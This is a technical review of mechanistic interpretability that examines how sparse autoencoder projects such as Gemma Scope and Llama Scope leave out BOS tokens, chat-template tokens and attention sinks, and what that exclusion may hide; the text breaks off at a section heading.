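# What interpretability misses by excluding control tokens and attention sinks

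## Chat templates, attention sinks and sparse dictionaries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network arrives at its output by studying the numbers inside it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. In one popular method, researchers train a second network to break these vectors into parts that a person can name.

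Researchers often leave out of that analysis the marker that opens the input, the markers that separate speakers in a chat, and positions where the activations take on extreme values. There are decent technical reasons for this. But in a chat model, the speaker markers distinguish the user's words from the assistant's, and the reply or refusal begins right after a run of them. The model may do separate computation at the excluded positions, and leaving them out may hide it.

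### One exchange, position by position

A base model is a language model after its first training, on a very large body of text, and it continues any text it receives. Further training turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. The chat model still only continues text, so the software around it has to write the conversation as one string. It does this with a chat template, which puts a fixed string of control tokens, role names and line breaks around each message. A control token is a vocabulary item that marks structure and does not stand for text.

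Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the template for Llama 3, a family of open models, and gives an example prompt with the single question "What is France's capital?". Here is that prompt, with the control tokens described in words and the first word of a reply added.

| Position | Token | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | marker for the start of the text | BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token |
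| 1 | marker that opens a role header | role header |
| 2 | "user" | role header |
| 3 | marker that closes a role header | role header |
| 4 | two line breaks (a single token) | end of the user header |
| 5 | "What" | user text |
| 6 | "is" | user text |
| 7 | "France" | user text |
| 8 | "'s" | user text |
| 9 | "capital" | user text |
| 10 | "?" | user text |
| 11 | marker for the end of a turn | post-instruction template token |
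| 12 | marker that opens a role header | post-instruction template token |
| 13 | "assistant" | post-instruction template token |
| 14 | marker that closes a role header | post-instruction template token |
| 15 | two line breaks (a single token) | post-instruction template token |
| 16 | "The" | first reply token |

The name for positions 11 to 15 follows *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which uses "post-instruction tokens" for all template tokens after the user's instruction.

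Only six of the sixteen prompt positions hold control tokens. The words "user" and "assistant" and the line breaks are ordinary vocabulary that can appear in any text, so a filter that looks only for control tokens misses them. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so it picks "The", the first word of the reply, from the vector at position 15, which holds a pair of line breaks.

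Real prompts often contain more text before the user's message. Meta's *Llama 3.1* shows a system message (general instructions to the model, such as "You are a helpful assistant") in its own turn before the user's. The same page lists a fourth role, for the output of tools, and a padding token, which makes texts equal in length so that a computer can process them together. Other model families use different markers. In Gemma, Google's open family, the assistant's role is named "model". Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* warns that users have to reproduce the format exactly for the model to work well. A base model needs only the BOS token followed by plain text.

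### The residual stream and causal attention

Current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At every position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 entries. It starts out as a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then reads it and adds something to it:

x ← x + a + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its feed-forward block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes to it stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. Interpretability work mostly takes its activation vectors from this stream.

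The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, using many heads in parallel. Attention in these models is causal, so a head at position i computes a score s only for i and each earlier position. It then turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions.

Because of that restriction, the residual stream at position 7 in the table can reflect "France" but not "capital". Position 11 is the first one after the complete question. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every prompt that opens with the same token, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes. With no system message, positions 1 to 4 are constant in the same way. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) study how chat models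 refuse harmful requests. They say they analyse only the end of the template because the part before the user's text cannot contain anything about the instruction.

The weights come from the softmax function. The weight that position i gives to position j is

exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + … + exp(sᵢ))

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights always add up to one. If a head can attend to only three tokens and all three match equally poorly, each gets a third of the weight. A head therefore can't give zero weight to every token, and most explanations of attention sinks start from this constraint.

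### Attention sinks and massive activations

In trained models, a few positions often receive most of the attention weight, even though they have no evident bearing on the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these positions "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama 2 7B, they found that every head above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. The token's identity hardly mattered. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended to the line breaks.

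Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B falls on the BOS token. They measure sinks by the share of heads that give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) introduced this measure and found that it tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

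Another way of counting finds sinks anywhere in a text. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of some 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the attention each position receives and mark positions far above the average. One threshold they cite is 1,000 times the average. Each position gives out weights that sum to one, so the average received is exactly one, and no position can exceed this threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. They also require a sink to carry little information, which is awkward here because it settles by definition whether sinks carry information. It is safer to define an attention sink as any position that receives a large share of attention, whatever its content.

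A massive activation is an extreme value in the residual stream itself. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines it as an entry with a magnitude above 100 that is also at least around 1,000 times the median of its layer's output. When Llama 2 7B processed short sentences, the median magnitude among about 40,000 values in a middle layer was 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The largest values were always in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates. These values appear abruptly at the second layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers.

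Which positions have them depends on the model:

- In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token does.
- In Llama 2 7B, the first token does, and so does the first full stop or line break in the text.
- In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, the set widens to other punctuation and to light words such as "and", "from" and "of".

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a BOS token also have an attention sink at position 0. The BOS token and the first position are therefore distinct, although they coincide in Llama 3.

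Massive activations and sinks usually occur at the same tokens, and many papers discuss them as one phenomenon. But massive activations can shrink greatly while sinks barely change, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the normalisation, the step that rescales vectors before or after each block. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and their measure of sinks was 46%. One variant reduced the largest activation to 92 but left the sinks at 42%, with prediction quality practically unchanged. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) similarly reports that adding a gate halved the largest values but barely changed attention to the first token.

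### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Most neurons, and most coordinates of an activation vector, don't stand for a single thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and stores each feature as a direction across many neurons.

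A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes the activation vector z at one position and passes it through two steps:

h = ReLU(zW + b)

ẑ = hD + c

The encoder multiplies z by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). Its output, h, has many more entries than z. The decoder then uses a second matrix D and an offset c to approximate the original vector from h. Each row of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of h gives its strength at this position. A direction and its strength together are called a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. For instance, in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers found a latent for "sycophantic praise" that is strongly active on phrases like "a generous and gracious man".

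Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is a penalty on the sum of the strengths in h, which pushes most of them to zero. Without it, the network could copy its input without separating it into features. The number α sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher value gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of h at each position.

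The loss does not depend on a vector's position in the text. Each position can supply one training example, and whoever builds the dictionary chooses which positions to include. They face the same choice when they measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs vectors and when they search for the texts that most activate a latent.

One way to see what chat training changed is to compare a base model with its chat version, but SAEs trained separately on the two models learn dictionaries whose entries do not correspond. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the same obstacle to following a model through its pretraining. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models.

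*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a crosscoder in which both models process the same text. Each latent has a single strength at each position but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's vector and one for the chat model's. The loss averages the two reconstruction errors and adds a term that brings unused latents back into use. A latent whose direction is long for the chat model and has almost no length for the base model is a candidate for something that chat training added. Judging by the paper's title, some of these candidates are artefacts of the method.

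### Activation patching and KL divergence

A dictionary can show that information is present at a position, but finding out whether the model uses it there requires intervening in the computation. Activation patching does this by replacing an internal activation with the one from another run and measuring how the output changes. Leong and colleagues give the example of running the model on "How to make a bomb", overwriting the activation at one position with its counterpart from "How to read a book", and measuring how much the probability of compliance rises. Because the positions have to line up, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

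Patching from another prompt cannot measure how much a model depends on position 0, one of the excluded positions. Causal attention gives that position the same vector in both runs, so the swap replaces the vector with an identical copy and the measured effect is exactly zero. To test the first token, an experimenter has to use a cruder intervention, such as deleting the token, setting its activations to zero, or bringing in a vector from another model.

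KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's predictions overall, whereas the probability of compliance tracks only one outcome. For next-token probabilities p before and q after, it is the sum over the vocabulary of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If a model gives two words 90% and 10% before an intervention and 50% each afterwards, the divergence is 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the order matters. Arditi and colleagues used KL divergence to check for side effects when searching for a direction that controls refusal. They discarded any candidate whose removal produced an average divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts, measured at the last position of the prompt.

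### Four kinds of position

Four kinds of position, often grouped together as "special tokens", need to be distinguished, mainly because causal attention allows them to hold very different information.

- The first token is position 0 in the table. It holds the BOS token in Llama 3, and in a model without one it holds whatever comes first. Its vectors cannot reflect anything later in the conversation. They may still serve some fixed purpose.
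- Template tokens before any user text are positions 1 to 4. They cannot reflect the user's request either, but when there is a system message, those that come after it can reflect what it says, including any instructions about character or role.
- Post-instruction template tokens are positions 11 to 15. They have the whole prompt before them, and the model draws the first word of its reply from the last of them.
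- Sinks that arise inside ordinary text are full stops, line breaks and words like "of" that attract heavy attention in some models. They can reflect everything up to the point where they stand, and no list of control tokens will find them.

Template tokens and attention sinks overlap somewhat. Qwen's chat format has no BOS token, so the first token is a template token, and the line breaks at positions 4 and 15 are a type of token that becomes a sink in some models.

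## Which positions are left out, and at what stage

Most published dictionaries miss the template tokens because their training text contains none. The filters that developers document remove much less, usually only the BOS token, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token and padding. A position can drop out of an analysis at five stages:

- The training text contains no chat template.
- Developers discard the vectors of certain tokens from the activation buffer, the store of vectors that training draws on.
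- A filter discards vectors with a very large norm (length), whatever their token.
- Developers mask positions when they score a dictionary, or when they build the dashboards and automatic labels that describe its latents.
- Researchers skip positions when they read latents, steer with them or draw circuit graphs.

Positions excluded at the first three stages are the hardest to restore, because the dictionary was never trained to reconstruct their vectors. Anyone with the released weights can recompute a score or redraw a graph with those positions included, but training a new dictionary takes far more compute.

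### Training text without a chat template

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nearly all are for base models, and their training text came from the same distribution as the first Gemma's pretraining text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Neither project wrapped these documents in a chat template. That is natural for a base model, but it becomes an omission when someone applies the SAEs to the chat version of the same model.

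Lieberum and colleagues give some evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model also work on its chat version. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then replaced its activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. The model predicted almost as well with dictionaries from the base model as with dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base dictionaries did less well on a second measure, the share of variance that the reconstruction misses. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because chat training adds some new features that have little effect on next-token prediction.

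The prediction test averages over reply text, and the results for the user's query are in an appendix. Averaging over a long reply gives very little weight to the one position from which the reply starts. A base dictionary could therefore do well on this test and still reconstruct the end of the template badly.

Software guides also start from plain text. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the library behind Llama Scope, uses SlimPajama in its examples and advises that the choice of pretraining corpus often matters little. That advice applies to pretraining corpora, not to conversations. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's *dictionary_learning*, a widely used code library, offers ready-made dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small base model. The dictionaries were trained on two billion tokens of the Pile, another pretraining corpus.

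Google has since changed its practice for chat models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had the Gemma 3 chat models answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then continued training the base model's dictionaries on these conversations. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE in the release has a chat counterpart of this kind. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (2025) likewise matches its training data to the chat model, in this case Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

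### Tokens dropped from the activation buffer

Tom Lieberum and colleagues collected vectors only from tokens that were "neither BOS, EOS, nor padding", where BOS and EOS mark the start and end of a text. Zhengfu He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens, put BOS in front, and excluded the BOS and EOS vectors from training. Neither team gives a reason where its paper describes the exclusion.

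In both projects the language model still processed the BOS token, so later positions could attend to it and their vectors include any information they took from it. Only the dictionary's training data excluded the BOS token's own vector. If someone later runs such a dictionary over a whole prompt, it will still return latent strengths at position 0, but there is little reason to trust them because the dictionary was not trained on that kind of vector.

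Lieberum and colleagues used a different rule for the Gemma 2 chat dictionaries. They took the same pretraining documents, put Gemma's opening for a user turn in front of each, and added the opening for the model's reply at the end. They trained on every position except the user prefix. They say they left out the prefix because its tokens have a much larger norm than others and are identical in every document.

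The template tokens at the end therefore stayed in, which makes this suite a partial counterexample to the idea that SAE developers discard template tokens. But a dictionary can learn only a limited amount from them. If the closing template takes five tokens, as it does for Llama 3, it makes up about 0.5% of a 1,024-token sequence. The text before it is also a stretch of web page or code, so the training data would rarely include activations from these positions after a harmful request or an instruction to play a character.

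It is less clear how Gemma Scope 2 treats turn markers. McDougall and colleagues say they describe training in detail only where it differs from the first release. They do not restate the buffer rule, and their main text does not mention turn markers. They may have carried over the general rule, which drops BOS, EOS and padding but keeps the whole template, or the rule for the Gemma 2 chat dictionaries, which also drops the user prefix. Either way, the tokens between the user's message and the reply stay in, this time after real user prompts.

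"EOS" can be ambiguous in a chat model. The model has to stop when its turn ends, so its software may register the end-of-turn marker as an end-of-sequence token. A filter for EOS would then also remove the first template token after the user's message. If a paper gives the rule only as "BOS, EOS and padding", readers can't tell whether that token was removed.

The libraries leave more to the user:

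- SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs. In Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to it, an example prepares text for GPT-2 in blocks of 128 tokens. It inserts a BOS token at the start of each block and an EOS token between documents. The guide does not list a setting that removes their vectors afterwards, and it refers readers to a configuration class for the full set of options.
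- The example buffer in dictionary_learning takes a stream of text, a model, a layer and some size limits. It has no argument for special tokens.
- The OpenMOSS guide mentions that the library can "filter unnecessary tokens" when it produces activations, without specifying which tokens those are. The settings in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* concern the dictionary's size, activation function and starting values, and none of them selects positions.

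None of this establishes what the code does by default, but some individual SAEs are better documented. Decode Research points out that SAEs trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face come with a file of their training settings.

### Dropping BOS and dropping the template

The term "special tokens" covers filters of very different reach. Applied to the sixteen prompt positions of the Llama 3 example about France's capital, four possible filters would give these results:

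| Filter | Positions removed | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|
| BOS, EOS and padding | 0 | 1–15 |
| BOS and the user header | 0–4 | 5–15 |
| Every control token | 0, 1, 3, 11, 12, 14 | 2, 4–10, 13, 15 |
| BOS and the whole template | 0–4, 11–15 | 5–10 |

Gemma Scope's base dictionaries and Llama Scope used the narrowest of these filters. The Gemma 2 chat dictionaries used a version of the filter that also removes the user header. Neither paper reports removing every control token or the whole template.

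Dropping the BOS token discards copies of a single vector in each layer. A dictionary trained on eight billion tokens in blocks of 1,024 would otherwise be trained on that vector nearly eight million times. Researchers can study it directly, without a dictionary, because each layer has only one.

Dropping the template tokens after the user's message discards vectors that, unlike the BOS vector, differ from one conversation to the next, so an argument that dropping BOS is harmless does not apply to them. Evidence that template tokens matter also does not show that Llama Scope's filter did any damage, because Llama Scope had no template tokens to drop.

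### Vectors filtered out for their norm

A norm filter discards every vector whose norm exceeds a threshold, perhaps some multiple of the typical norm, so the developer doesn't need a list of tokens. Developers usually do this because a few enormous vectors can dominate the squared error. Such a filter would catch attention sinks inside ordinary text if they carry massive activations, such as the first full stop in Llama 2 7B. It could also remove a template token in one model and keep the same token in another.

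The Gemma 2 chat dictionaries are the closest example in the documents above to filtering vectors by norm, since large norm was one of the two reasons for dropping the user prefix. But Lieberum and colleagues chose those positions in advance and did not measure each vector against a threshold.

The training descriptions of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope contain no norm filter. Both teams multiply all vectors by one fixed number so that the average size is the same from layer to layer, which leaves a vector 100 times longer than its neighbours still 100 times longer. By their documented rules, both projects therefore kept any sinks that arose at punctuation or common words and trained their dictionaries on those positions.

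Both base-model suites leave out the first token, whose vector never varies, but include attention sinks in the middle of a text, whose vectors can vary.

### Masks in scores, dashboards and labels

Lieberum and colleagues scored their dictionaries on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens when averaging the results. McDougall and colleagues used the same number and length of sequences and the same mask for Gemma Scope 2. Both teams also masked these tokens when counting how often each latent is active.

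Applying the mask to reconstruction scores is consistent with the buffer rule, since it makes little sense to score a dictionary on vectors its developers withheld from it. The prediction score, however, comes from a run in which the dictionary's reconstructions replace the model's own vectors. Lieberum and colleagues say the mask applies when results are aggregated, but in their account of the metric they don't specify whether the BOS vector itself stayed intact during that run. Many heads attend heavily to the first token, so a poor reconstruction there could disturb every later position.

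If activity counts exclude the BOS token, a latent that responded only to that token would have a measured frequency of zero and would look unused. A latent that responded only to template tokens would also look unused on plain text, even without a mask, because plain text contains no template tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues also plotted reconstruction error by position in the sequence, again with special tokens masked. Error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. Reconstruction quality therefore depends on position even among ordinary tokens. But they used ordinary pretraining text, so the curves don't cover the positions before a reply.

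McDougall and colleagues state that their evaluations use pretraining text unless they note otherwise. For example, their published test of automatic labels covers the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Their main results include no separate score for the template positions of the chat models, though the chat dictionaries may well reconstruct those positions accurately. The missing score matters because Google recommends the suite on its *Gemma Scope* page for analysing chat behaviour and refusal mechanisms.

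Dashboards also depend on the text used to build them. A dashboard is a page that shows the passages where a latent is most active, and people usually judge a latent by it. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts dashboards, built the ones for a set of GPT-2 small dictionaries from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens), all from a collection of web text. GPT-2 has no chat template, so these dashboards leave out no template tokens. Dashboards for a chat model would need conversations in the sample to show latents that respond to the template.

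Control tokens sometimes appear on dashboards. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labels one latent in an early layer of GPT-2 small "special tokens indicating the end of text", while GPT-4o mini labels the same latent "empty or unfilled segments in the text". If the first label is right, the dashboard sample included the end-of-text token and the dictionary has a latent for it. The disagreement suggests that automatic labelling is less reliable for tokens that have no ordinary meaning.

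### Positions skipped in reading, steering and circuit graphs

A dictionary that covers every position still produces far more output than anyone can read. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, note that a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent activations. Many of these concern syntax or particular word choices and have no bearing on safety. Researchers have to leave something out, and positions that look like formatting are an obvious choice.

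Some studies focus on the template and its control tokens instead of ignoring them. In their work on refusal, Leong and colleagues analysed only the end of the template. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* reports that steering through latents at special tokens improved the quality of the model's output.

Attribution graphs raise a separate problem at position 0. These graphs show which latents are active on one prompt and how strongly each contributes to other latents and to the predicted token. Researchers usually build them from transcoders, sparse dictionaries that approximate what a feed-forward block computes from its input. McDougall and colleagues explain that holding the attention pattern fixed makes the connections between transcoder latents linear, and so much easier to trace.

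Because the attention pattern is held fixed, an attribution graph can show what a head carries from one position to another, but not why the head put most of its weight on the first token. If the transcoders' training data contained no BOS vectors, the latents that the graph displays at position 0 are also unreliable.

McDougall and colleagues compare several kinds of attribution graph but don't state how they treat the first position. Their example runs the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on the fragment "The National Data Authority (N", which they print without chat markup. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the transcoders for such graphs but gives no advice about the first position either. Readers would need to check a graphing tool's code to learn whether it drops the first position, keeps it or treats it separately.

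### The audit by project

In the table, "not stated" means that the project's description of that step does not make clear which positions, if any, are left out. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, a few months after the date on the technical paper.

| Project | Date | Text used | Positions dropped | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, base models (Lieberum and colleagues) | 2024 | Pretraining text, no template | BOS, EOS, padding; the whole template is absent | Training text, buffer, scores |
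| Gemma Scope, chat model (Lieberum and colleagues) | 2024 | Pretraining documents inside a chat template | User prefix; closing template kept | Buffer |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | 2024 | SlimPajama, no template | Start and end of text; the whole template is absent | Training text, buffer |
| Gemma Scope 2, base models (McDougall and colleagues) | 2025 | Pretraining text, no template | BOS, EOS and padding in scores; buffer rule not restated | Training text, scores |
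| Gemma Scope 2, chat models (McDougall and colleagues) | 2025 | User prompts with the models' own replies | Not stated for turn markers | Buffer unclear |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dictionaries (*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*) | 2025 | Data matched to the chat model | Special tokens available for steering | Counter-case |
| SAELens guide (Decode Research) | Undated | Plain text with BOS and EOS inserted | Not stated | Default unclear |
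| dictionary_learning guide (Marks and colleagues) | 2024 | Plain text | Not stated | Default unclear |
| OpenMOSS guide (OpenMOSS) | Undated | SlimPajama | "Unnecessary tokens", not specified | Buffer |
| GPT-2 small dashboards (Neuronpedia) | Undated | Web text, 128-token prompts | Not stated; one label refers to end-of-text tokens | Dashboards |

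## The case for leaving them out

The case for exclusion is strongest for the BOS token. Its vector cannot depend on what the user writes, and its norm can be large enough to dominate a dictionary's training. The token seems to serve mainly as a place for attention heads to put weight when their output isn't needed. These arguments are weaker for sinks inside ordinary text, and they give little reason to drop the template tokens after the user's message.

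### The first token's vector does not depend on the prompt

Causal attention implies that, in a given model, the residual stream at position 0 depends at every layer only on which token is at that position. The proof takes only a few lines. We number the layers from 0 and write x⁽ˡ⁾ for the residual stream at position 0 as it enters layer l.

At the bottom of the network, the stream x⁽⁰⁾ is the learned vector for the token, plus a learned vector for the position in models like GPT-2, so by construction it does not depend on any other token.

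Now suppose the claim holds for x⁽ˡ⁾. An attention head at position 0 has only one position to attend to, so it computes a single score s₀, and its softmax weight is

exp(s₀) / exp(s₀) = 1

whatever the score. The head's output is then a fixed linear function of the normalised x⁽ˡ⁾. The feed-forward block also reads only position 0. Both additions in the update

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + a + m

therefore depend only on x⁽ˡ⁾, and so x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ depends only on the first token as well. By induction the claim holds at every layer.

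If every prompt opens with the same BOS token, the BOS vector at each layer is the same for every prompt. It contains no information about the user's request, the system message or an instruction to play a character, so no probe or dictionary could recover them from it.

The proof assumes fixed weights, but chat training changes them, so a base model and its chat version can have different BOS vectors. A crosscoder trained without BOS positions would not show this difference. The loss is small, since anyone can compare the two vectors directly.

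The same reasoning applies to any fixed opening, such as the user header in the example about France's capital, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. It stops applying at the first token that varies, so it doesn't cover the post-instruction template tokens, a full stop in the middle of a text, or a user header that follows a variable system message.

The case is less clear for models without a BOS token, because the first token can differ between prompts. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, on inputs from several tasks. After layer 7, where the massive activation appears, the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction across all the inputs. This evidence is weaker than a proof, since small differences could survive, but it suggests that little of the first word's identity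 remains in that vector in the middle layers.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the massive activation at the first token is the same on every input, but the strength of the attention sink varies with the prompt. In Pythia 410M, a small base model, this variation was concentrated in the middle layers. The variation has to come from the later positions, which determine how strongly they attend to the first token. A dictionary that covers those positions can therefore still capture it, even if the first token is excluded.

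### One long vector can dominate the training data

A dictionary's loss adds up squared errors, so a long vector counts for far more than a short one. Suppose that ordinary positions have vectors of length 1 and the first position has a vector of length r. In a text of n positions, the first one then supplies this share of the total squared length:

r² / (r² + n − 1)

With 1,024 positions and r = 10, that is 100/1,123, or about 9%. With r = 30, it is 900/1,923, or about 47%. The table extends the calculation to longer vectors and shorter texts. Its last column applies when developers rescale the vectors so their mean squared length is 1.

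| Length of first vector (ordinary = 1) | Share of squared length, 128 positions | Share of squared length, 1,024 positions | Length of an ordinary vector after rescaling, 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 9% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 88% | 47% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 91% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

The last row is plausible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on 7,500 school maths problems and report that the length of the BOS vector jumped by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. They also proved that a single direction in activation space must account for at least as large a share of the total squared length as the first token does. So in the last row, nearly all the squared length the dictionary has to reconstruct lies along one direction.

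The first vector is so long that even a good reconstruction leaves a large squared error. Suppose its length is 1,000 and ordinary vectors have length 1. If the dictionary's reconstruction of the first vector is off by 1% of its length, the squared error is 100, the same as the total from failing to reconstruct 100 ordinary vectors at all.

The BOS token can also distort rescaling, which Lieberum and colleagues use so that training settings, especially the weight of the sparsity penalty, carry over between layers. If the average included a first vector of length 1,000, ordinary vectors would shrink to a length of 0.03. In the loss given earlier, their squared errors would fall by a factor of nearly 1,000, but the penalty on their latents would fall by a factor of only about 31. The penalty would then weigh about 31 times as much as intended, and the dictionary would describe ordinary text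 with too few latents. Dropping the BOS token before computing the average avoids this.

One might reply that a constant vector is easy to reconstruct. The dictionary needs only one of its 16,000 latents to point along that vector and activate at the first position.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how dictionaries deal with the problem. They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents per position on a middle layer of each of ten models, using short passages from Wikipedia. Because of massive activations, the direction along which the activations varied most accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

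Only five of the ten dictionaries had a latent that pointed closely along this direction. Each of the ten had 38 to 106 latents that pointed partly along it and together reconstructed it. These were about 1% of the latents in use, but at positions with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they took up about 63 of the 64 active slots, leaving almost none for other information at those positions.

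Many combinations of latents can reconstruct a vector along the dominant direction equally well. For example, suppose two latents point 60 degrees to either side of that direction. Each has half its length along it, so if both are active with strength r, the halves add up to r and the sideways parts cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents, not their strength, so it penalizes this pair no more than a single aligned latent, provided both fit within the 64 allowed.

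A penalty on strength should favour the single latent, since the pair needs a total strength of 2r. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a dictionary trained from a different random start rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. But the penalty did not reduce the job to one latent, because the number of partly aligned latents also rose, from about 65 to about 1,300.

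Two common ways of judging a dictionary suffer as a result:

- Variance explained becomes too flattering. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.
- Importance rankings pick out the wrong latents. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they remove each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Most of the top latents were pieces of the dominant direction.

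So the reply fails for the dictionaries in this test, and leaving massive activations in does distort the results. Whether leaving them out gives a better dictionary for ordinary text is much less clear. Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries after discarding every vector more than ten times the median length. On the remaining tokens, the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction was lower than with standard dictionaries by about 1.5% in GPT-2, 0.4% in Pythia-1.4B and 1.4% in Gemma-2-2B, but 23% higher in Qwen-2.5-7B.

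Delisle and Tan handle the long vectors without dropping any positions. They subtract each vector's component along the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the rankings had been unreliable, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then reappeared across runs. Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The scale argument is therefore a reason to treat one direction separately, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping positions.

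Dropping only the BOS token also works better in some models than in others, depending on where their massive activations are. When Delisle and Tan left out only the first position, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which suggests that Qwen has massive activations at other positions too.

Longer texts dilute the effect, as the formula predicts. For a published Pythia-160M dictionary, the dominant direction's share was 88% with texts of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with about 2,000. Delisle and Tan trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, so their results probably overstate the problem for developers who use 1,024-token passages.

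Dead latents, which never become active and so waste capacity, do not seem to be another reason to drop the first token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces them to coordinates whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. A massive first token does not fit that pattern, because a spike of size r at one position in n adds only r/n to a coordinate's average but about r/√n to its standard deviation. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the spike adds 1/32 as much to the average as to the standard deviation. Consistent with this, Simon and colleagues used identical settings and found almost no dead latents in GPT-2, which has massive activations at its first token, and over 70% in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

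### Sinks let attention heads add almost nothing

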